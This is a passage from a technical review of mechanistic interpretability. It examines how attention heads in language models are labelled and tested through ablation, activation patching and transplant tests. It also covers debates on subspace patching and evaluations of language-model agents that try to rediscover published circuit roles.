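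He ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of a model and a computation. The most instructive case was time arithmetic in Qwen. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which cuts its probability by a factor of about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats. The leading head was L0H0, in the first layer. Restoring its output at the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%.

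A researcher might now suspect that the rest of the model uses L0H0's output to determine whether to add or subtract. Suppose one prompt is "What time is three hours after four o'clock?" and another is the same except that "before" replaces "after". If the researcher is right, moving L0H0's output from the "after" prompt to the "before" prompt should make the model more likely to answer seven o'clock than one o'clock.

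L0H0 was moving general information about the source prompt. Transplanting its output from addition prompts into subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, which would have looked like the transfer of addition without a control. For the control, Quirke made transplants between prompts that asked for the same operation in different surroundings. There was no operation to transfer, yet the score of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The scores of impossible answers in the right format also rose.

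None of the other heads that the models needed during the prompt passed the transfer test either. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
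| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

A failed transfer is informative only if the method could have detected a successful one. Quirke therefore tested the method on internal states that he had independent reason to think would transfer. In Qwen, adding a vector known to represent a comparison task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

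He also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. Only one stored the choice of operation compactly in its residual stream. In that copy, the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. Both successes involve the residual stream, so they don't show that the method could detect an instruction carried by a single head in a large model.

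Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable signal. MLPs or groups of heads might carry one. Each task had only 25 questions with fixed wording, and he doesn't report confidence intervals for every head transplant. He also tested a direction in Qwen's residual stream that distinguished plus from minus inside longer sums such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, which rules out a success rate above about 11% for that direction in that place.

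### Is transfer a fair demand?

A label should have to pass the transfer test only if it implies that the transfer will work. If L0H0 is "needed for questions about times", ablating it should damage performance on those questions and restoring it should repair the damage, and both happened. Only a label like "selects addition" implies that transplanting the head's output will turn subtraction into addition, so the failed transfer is evidence against that label alone. A descriptive label such as "previous token head" implies nothing about transplants.

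The label "S-inhibition" implies that these heads change where the name movers attend. When Wang and colleagues transplanted the four heads' output between prompts, the model's answer changed according to the position encoded in that output, which ablation alone could not have shown. The S-inhibition heads therefore pass a form of Quirke's hardest test, at least among prompts with similar wording.

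A failed transplant is harder to interpret than a successful one. In Quirke's test, the target prompt still contains the word "before", and every other head still processes it, so one head's signal to add might be real but too weak to change the output. The vector for the comparison task, for example, clearly carries a task but could not override an explicit instruction.

L0H0 was also unlikely to carry a finished instruction, because the residual stream it reads in the first layer holds little more than the words themselves. The heads from later layers in the table were better candidates, and they failed too.

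### Transplants that open a dormant route

Even a successful transplant can support the wrong label if researchers move only part of an activation. In the case from GPT-2 small described earlier, patching one direction in an MLP changed the model's preference although patching the whole MLP did not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* explains how this can happen with a network of three units that simply outputs its input $x$:

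| Unit | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 |
| 2 | always 0 | 2 |
| 3 | $x$ | 1 |

Unit 3 does all the work. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no influence on the output, and unit 2 could influence the output but never varies. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, a researcher changes the target's activation only along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,v$$

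Suppose the source input is 5 and the target input is 1, so the activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and suppose $v$ points equally along units 1 and 2. Patching along $v$ changes the target activation to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 5, although the patch didn't change unit 3. The patch used the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2, which is normally inactive.

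This can easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of their independent directions have no effect on its output. An algorithm that searches for any direction that changes the answer can combine one of these ineffective directions with a dormant one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They helped to develop the search method, and they regard the directions it finds as real facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the check for dormant routes, which patches only the part of a direction that later components can use, can reject a genuine direction. When they applied it to unit 3 in the network above, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the one unit responsible for the output looked like an illusion.

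That figure depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues did not rescale it, and they state that doing so would make the result worse, but rescaling actually brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, because a different choice of axes would swap the directions' roles. They argue that this can't happen as easily in a real model, where the new axes would have to mix separate components.

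The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Patching the MLP direction nearly halved the logit difference but switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to find anything. They point out that if a model gives one name a probability of 50.5%, lowering it to 50.25% halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't switch the answer.

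Wu and colleagues' results on attention heads illustrate that reply. They looked for a direction in each layer 8 head that would make GPT-2 small act as if the names were in the other order, and no single head switched the answer. A search across the whole layer got worse most when it left out L8H6 or L8H10, which agrees with the 2022 study, but those two heads together switched fewer than 20% of answers. L9H9 alone also scored zero when they looked for the correct name in its output. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads process this information in a very distributed way. The results favour labels for groups over labels for single heads, but a head that contributes a third of the effect needed to switch an answer would also score zero on a measure that counts only switched answers.

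Wang and colleagues replaced the whole output of each S-inhibition head, so their transplants avoid the problem of dormant routes within a component. That problem matters more for newer labels that researchers attach to a direction inside a head or an MLP.

### Opposite effects under one label

A group of heads can also seem unimportant because its members have opposing effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this among candidate "function-vector heads". (This is not the Wang who was first author of the IOI study.) A function vector is an average of head outputs that can make a model perform a task without examples. Adding one for antonyms, for instance, can make a model answer with the opposite of a word.

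The experiments used three Pythia models and prompts with four examples of a hidden rule. Each example gave two numbers and a label, such as "3,5,A", and the model had to label a fifth pair. In one family of rules, the label depended on a comparison between numbers, such as A when the sum was above 7. In the other, it depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

Wang selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, then changed the rule in the examples and measured how each head's contribution affected the answer. "Writers" supported the right label and "cancellers" opposed it. Wang fixed these groups before removing them on 500 new prompts. In Pythia-410M, on the rules that compared numbers, the results were:

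| Heads removed | Change in log-odds of the right label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.6% |
| Writers | −0.25 | 49.4% |
| Cancellers | +0.29 | 61.4% |
| Both | 0.00 | 57.6% |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across both families of rules and all three models. Someone who removed the whole group and looked only at the log-odds would wrongly conclude that its heads do nothing.

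The models were barely better than chance at these tasks, though, and the effect on accuracy depends on how the heads are removed. Those figures come from setting outputs to zero. When Wang replaced the outputs with their averages instead, removing both groups together raised accuracy in all six settings, to as much as 67%. For the divisibility rules, this increase might come from a bias toward the more common label. If the numbers were drawn evenly, always answering "not divisible" would be right about 71% of the time. The log-odds are more consistent. With either method, removing writers lowered them and removing cancellers raised them.

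To find out what the cancellers contributed, Wang split each head's output by the position it came from. For 20 of the 27 cancellers, most of the contribution came from the examples and the question. Attention patterns would have suggested the wrong label, perhaps "punctuation heads", because the cancellers attended less to the example labels than the writers did and more to the comma and space that separate the items.

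Wang then kept every attention weight fixed and shuffled the value vectors among the positions. If a head opposed the right answer regardless of what it read, shuffling would make little difference. In the strongest canceller of each setting, shuffling removed 52% to 83% of the negative contribution, so the opposition depends on which content receives the attention. The test covers only the head's direct contribution to the logits, not what later heads do with its output.

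The label "canceller" also depends on the task. Wang used the number-comparison rules to find a group of cancellers in Pythia-410M. Removing that group lowered the logit of the right answer by 1.56 when the task was to give antonyms, so the heads helped on that task. On questions about capital cities, they still opposed the right answer. These heads may not all be "function-vector heads" either, because Wang didn't select them by the standard procedure for finding such heads.

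### Heads named for where they attend

Labels based on attention are the easiest to produce, and two recent studies used removal to check them. In October 2026, Kadir and Sonntag examined "visual heads", which researchers usually find by ranking heads by their attention to the relevant part of an image. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B which of four things a photograph showed, then prevented a set of 100 heads from attending to the image. They did the same with an unrelated photograph that showed none of the four. Their necessity score is

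$$\text{necessity} = \text{drop}_{\text{matched}} - \text{drop}_{\text{mismatched}}$$

where each drop is the fall in the probability of the correct option. Damage that has nothing to do with the content of the image should affect both cases and cancel out.

The drop for unrelated photographs was close to zero, so subtracting it changed little. Removing heads can't lower performance much when the photograph doesn't show the right answer, much as Huang's model couldn't get worse at addition. Kadir and Sonntag therefore also tested sets of heads chosen to cause general damage, including whole layers and 400 random heads. None of these sets scored above 0.025.

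The results depended heavily on how they had chosen the heads:

| How the 100 heads were chosen | Necessity |
|---|---|
| Most attention to images in general | −0.002 |
| Attention to the right region, from the prompt's last token | −0.002 |
| Attention to the right region, from the words of a question about what is happening there | 0.036 |
| Attention to the right region, from the words of a request such as "Find the truck" | 0.126 |

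The model could do this task without the heads that attend most to images, even though they are the most obvious candidates for the label "visual head". It required the heads in the last row while it was processing the question. Blocking those heads' attention to the image only at the last token had no effect.

The same pattern appeared in two other models, with smaller scores of 0.054 and 0.029. It did not hold in Qwen3.5-9B, where a set chosen by attention from the last token was also necessary. When Kadir and Sonntag changed only the position from which they measured attention, about half of the 100 heads were typically replaced. A label like "visual head" should therefore come with the model and the selection method that produced it.

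Removing heads gave even less support to the label "novelty head" in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026). These heads attend to whatever stands out in a sequence, such as the B in AAABAAA, and people completing the same sequences tend to look there too. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best fitted the label lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Across 17 models, removing novelty heads did less harm on average than removing the same number at random. The label is also very loose, since nearly half of all heads met its threshold.

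"Repetition heads", which attend to the repeated elements, mattered somewhat more. Removing 130 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the output of later heads. Pinier and colleagues say they use both names for attention profiles, not for established functions.

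## How should heads be named, and can language models do the naming?

Researchers can refer to an attention head by its coordinates (L9H9), by where it attends ("previous token head"), by what it writes ("copy suppression head") or by its role in a task ("S-inhibition head"). Coordinates are the safest but don't describe what the head does, while role names explain the most and are the easiest to get wrong. Language models can now write descriptive names, which researchers mostly check against published names or ordinary text. Neither check reliably separates a good name from a similar but worse one.

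### Four kinds of name

| Kind of name | Example | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | L9H9 | Exact, and assumes nothing about function | Hard to remember, and applies to one trained model |
| Attention pattern | Previous token head | Anyone can check it on any text | Leaves out what the head writes |
| Output | Copy suppression head | Predicts an effect on the logits | Misses output that only later heads use |
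| Role in a task | S-inhibition head | Explains how the parts fit together | May mean nothing outside the task |

Coordinates are neutral names of the kind McDermott recommended, but they don't carry over to a retrained model, where a different head may do the same job.

A name for an attention pattern works best when it comes with a score. *Gaze Heads* (2026) gave a model a six-panel comic strip and asked what was happening in one of the panels. The paper scored each head by its attention to that panel and called the top 100 "gaze heads". When the model described the whole strip freely, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text, but the attention of 100 other heads did not. The score gives the human-sounding word "gaze" an exact meaning, though it doesn't cover what the heads write.

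Other researchers name heads by their output. *Head Pursuit* (2025) scores heads by how well their output matches a chosen subject, such as colours or numbers, and reports that reversing the sign of the matching heads does targeted damage. MAPS, a method covered in the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), uses only a head's weights. It calculates which tokens the head would promote for each token it might attend to, then compares the result with known relations, such as country to capital. This shows what a head could do, but not whether it ever attends to a country in real text. Output-based names also suit the S-inhibition heads poorly, because the position signal those heads write isn't a word.

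### For and against memorable names

The best argument for memorable names is that other people can test them. *Attention Head Labels* treats names as hypotheses about interventions. For example, if a head is a copying head, ablating it should change copying. McDougall and colleagues found "negative name mover" too narrow and replaced it, which was possible because the name made a specific claim about what the head does. "L10H7" only gives the head's location. Names also help researchers look for the same mechanism in another model, where the coordinates will be different.

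Readers may mistake a head's name for the finding. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging interpretability claims, separates a head's identity from its role. "L9H9 is in the IOI circuit" requires evidence that changing the head changes the output. "L9H9 is a name mover" also requires evidence about what the head computes and whether it does the same thing elsewhere. The guide criticizes most papers for moving from one claim to the other within a sentence.

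Names can turn into claims about purpose as later papers repeat them. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) describes the previous token head as "designed to attend to the relationship between current and prior tokens", and also describes "Truthfulness Heads" that keep a model's answers accurate. Nobody designed these heads for these roles, since training set their weights.

A suggested name can also influence the people checking it. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed machine-written descriptions of features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a model. When the examples were ambiguous, the descriptions anchored the experts' interpretations. One expert read the descriptions before looking at the examples.

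### A label that states its limits

A compromise is to keep the short name but define it once with a longer label that gives the model, the inputs, the effect and the strongest test passed. A template in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* similarly lists a claim, the tests it has met, the tests still open and the scope. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to do something similar for whole papers by saying whether a claim is causal, listing the assumptions behind it, testing at least one and explaining what would change if the assumptions failed. None of the 10 papers they first audited had a section on those assumptions.

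The "strongest test" should be the hardest one that could have refuted this particular label. Philip Quirke's four kinds of evidence (necessity, decodability, same-prompt repair and cross-prompt transfer) are a useful list to choose from, but passing a later one doesn't make up for skipping one that the label depends on. Using results already described, the two best-known labels become:

| | "Name mover" | "S-inhibition" |
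|---|---|---|
| Model and heads | GPT-2 small: L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | GPT-2 small: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, as a group |
| Inputs | IOI prompts, with the names in either order | IOI prompts, with the names in either order |
| Effect | Attend from END to a name and raise its logit | Move the name movers' attention away from one name, mostly according to its position |
| Strongest test passed | Copied the wrong name when researchers redirected their attention to it | When transplanted output carried conflicting signals, the answer followed the position |

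The second label fits "position pointer" better than it fits its own short name.

These labels are too long for a diagram of 26 heads, and the one for "S-inhibition" still relies on the short name "name movers". They also go out of date. The "inputs" entry for L9H9 is already incomplete, because the head also copies the letters of acronyms.

A more serious drawback is that a carefully limited label is harder to refute. "Name mover" implied something about names in general, so researchers could find out where it failed. A label restricted to IOI prompts implies nothing about how the head behaves on acronyms. Researchers should therefore state separately how far they expect the label to extend, and mark that claim as a guess.

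A precisely worded claim can still be wrong. The example in Mechanistic Validity's template calls the three name movers necessary and sufficient for their behaviour in IOI, but removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Its sufficiency figure, 87%, matches the one Wang and colleagues reported for the whole 26-head circuit. The guide also recommends stating the share of tested cases in which a claim holds, and gives 76.9% for copy suppression in L10H7, but McDougall and colleagues reported that figure as a share of the head's effect, not of cases.

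*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* shows that faithfulness scores for the IOI circuit and two others change greatly with details of the experiment. A label that includes a score should therefore also state the type of ablation used.

### Can an agent rediscover the published roles?

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could explain heads as well as the researchers who first studied them. They built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six published circuits, including the IOI circuit without its backup name movers. For each component, the agent received 20 prompts and tools for measuring attention, converting outputs into logits and patching activations. It proposed several hypotheses, then ran experiments and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component.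 Claude then sorted the components into groups by their descriptions.

A second model, GPT-5, scored each description by matching it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent scored fairly well but did not consistently match the experts. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in a single step, scored about as well.

Matching is a lenient test because a description only has to be closer to the right published one than to the others. In a sample run, the agent described L9H9 as a "human recipient identification" mechanism that doesn't respond to companies. But Ortu and colleagues found that L9H9 copies "Google". The agent added that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human social interactions follow reciprocal patterns, a claim about purpose that none of its experiments tested. A judge could still reasonably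 match this description to "name mover".

### Reciting the answer

The IOI circuit is famous enough that models' training data includes descriptions of it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web, it listed the heads and their roles. It gave all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads correctly, but it also listed L1H4 and L2H2 as duplicate token heads, which the 2022 study does not.

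GPT-5, the judge, made more mistakes. It listed L7H6 as an S-inhibition head, which it isn't, and left out three of the four real ones. It wrote that these heads lower the logit of the subject's name, which is much the same confusion as in the survey by Zheng and colleagues. It also wrote that L10H7 suppresses the subject's name, when that head actually suppresses the correct name.

Recall of published findings was hard to spot in the agent's normal work. Claude did not mention recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, although the simpler system did once call L9H9 a "name mover". On a less famous circuit, Claude reported not knowing the findings but still guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published one from a single example.

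Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies of those results to find out how much the systems relied on evidence. Scores hardly changed until the shuffled copies made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then they fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the scores, since scores based only on memory would not have fallen. But the steady scores at lower noise levels could come from memory or from a pattern still visible through the noise.

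### Why agreement is not a test

An agent with no memory of the IOI paper could still repeat the paper's mistakes. If it studied only the usual prompts, where the token and position signals agree, it might describe a head as "suppresses the subject" and have that description counted as correct, although the position signal matters more. Two investigators can easily agree on the wrong description when they examine the same ambiguous evidence.

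The published label may also be doubtful. Earlier researchers called L2H6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The agent's disagreement with the label was probably more informative than agreement would have been.

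### Swapping heads instead

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score groups of heads without using published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately, and define the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{JSD_{QK}} + \sqrt{JSD_{OV}}\right)$$

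where each $JSD$ (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far the swap moves the model's predicted probabilities. They then calculate a silhouette score, which compares each head's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | One-go system (average) |
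|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones everywhere, which is good evidence that heads with a shared label tend to have something in common. But the scores are low, especially for coloured objects. The measure also doesn't depend on the names, so renaming the name movers "verb finders" would leave their score the same. And two heads that matter little for a task may look alike because swapping them changes nothing. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems unsolved.

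### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to test agents on models that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. The programs give the true role of each of the 163 components. The researchers left out two IOI models because agents might remember the answers.

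The agents chose one of five tags for each component and wrote a description. The best of four language models got 79% of the tags right and the worst 67%. These scores are less impressive than they look because the tags seem to follow the type of component. The 32 "aggregators" and 11 "routers" add up to 43, which is also the number of attention components. If the tags do follow type, an agent could score 64% by calling every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a "mapper".

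The written descriptions are a better test. Their average quality ranged from 0.25 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. They failed more often at the next stage, where they made incomplete plans for testing a hypothesis, wrote code that didn't run or left hypotheses unresolved. All of these models date from before June 2026, and newer ones may do better.

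### Scoring a description by its predictions

Another way to score a description is to test how well it predicts what a component will do on new text. Most of this work concerns neurons and sparse autoencoder features. In simulation scoring, a language model uses the description to predict how active the component will be at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that in the best-known study, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In detection scoring, the language model only predicts whether a passage activates the component. Intervention scoring tests whether changing the component has the described effect.

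An attention head is harder to describe this way because it produces a whole grid of attention weights. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, therefore had language models write a short Python program for each head that predicts the grid from the text. They scored the programs on new children's stories by

$$IoU = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

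where $A$ is the real attention and $\hat{A}$ the prediction. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John", and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The score for that row is (0.6 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67.

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, a program written from another head's examples fitted better than the one written from the head's own. The average score was 0.46 for a head's own program and 0.61 for the best available one. Many of the heads attend mainly to the first token, so their programs may be nearly interchangeable.

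Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the ones the programs predicted. Doing this for a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. But they replaced the best-fitting heads first, and in TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did no more harm than replacing them, up to about a quarter of the heads. The programs also predict only where a head attends, not what it writes.

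### Do the tests include near misses?

A near miss is an example that fits one description but not a close rival. An expert in *DECODE* found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". Each description looked accurate by itself, but reading the two side by side showed the expert that the first feature covered every "sta" word *except* "state". Passages chosen at random would rarely contain "state", so they would rarely expose the mistake. EleutherAI, a research group, warns that several common scoring methods have this weakness and suggests taking counterexamples from similar features.

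McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, shows how often descriptions fail to separate features. Experts had labelled 722 features in two models, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101. Sharing is harmless if the features really do the same thing, but detection scores can't show whether they do. McCann proposes a score that compares feature $f$ with its $k$ most similar neighbours:

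$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\left(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right)$$

Here $t^+$ is a text that activates $f$ but not its neighbour $g$, and $t^-$ is a text that activates $g$ but not $f$. $J$ is a language model's estimate, from the description alone, that $f$ is active. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test, which would take about 32 times as many language model calls as a single detection score.

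Some researchers already use near misses to test labels for features. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* used similar sentences that don't activate a feature to catch descriptions that are too broad. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* inserted words typical of reasoning into ordinary text and had a language model write further counterexamples. Most of the supposed reasoning features responded to superficial cues.

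The methods for attention heads are less demanding. Hayes and colleagues tried wrong programs, which quickly ruined the models' predictions, but they drew those programs at random from other categories. A closer alternative to L9H9's label would be "attends to the first name", tested on sentences with the names in both orders. To tell name movers from negative name movers, the judge would also have to predict which logits rise.

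Language models could easily write many such prompts. Haklay and colleagues' agent already writes some, but doing so doesn't raise its score. The prompts also need checking. To test whether a head responds to things other than people, the agent wrote a sentence about a company and a client that ended "The company sent a proposal to". The natural next word is "the", so a head might not promote "client" here even if it can copy it.
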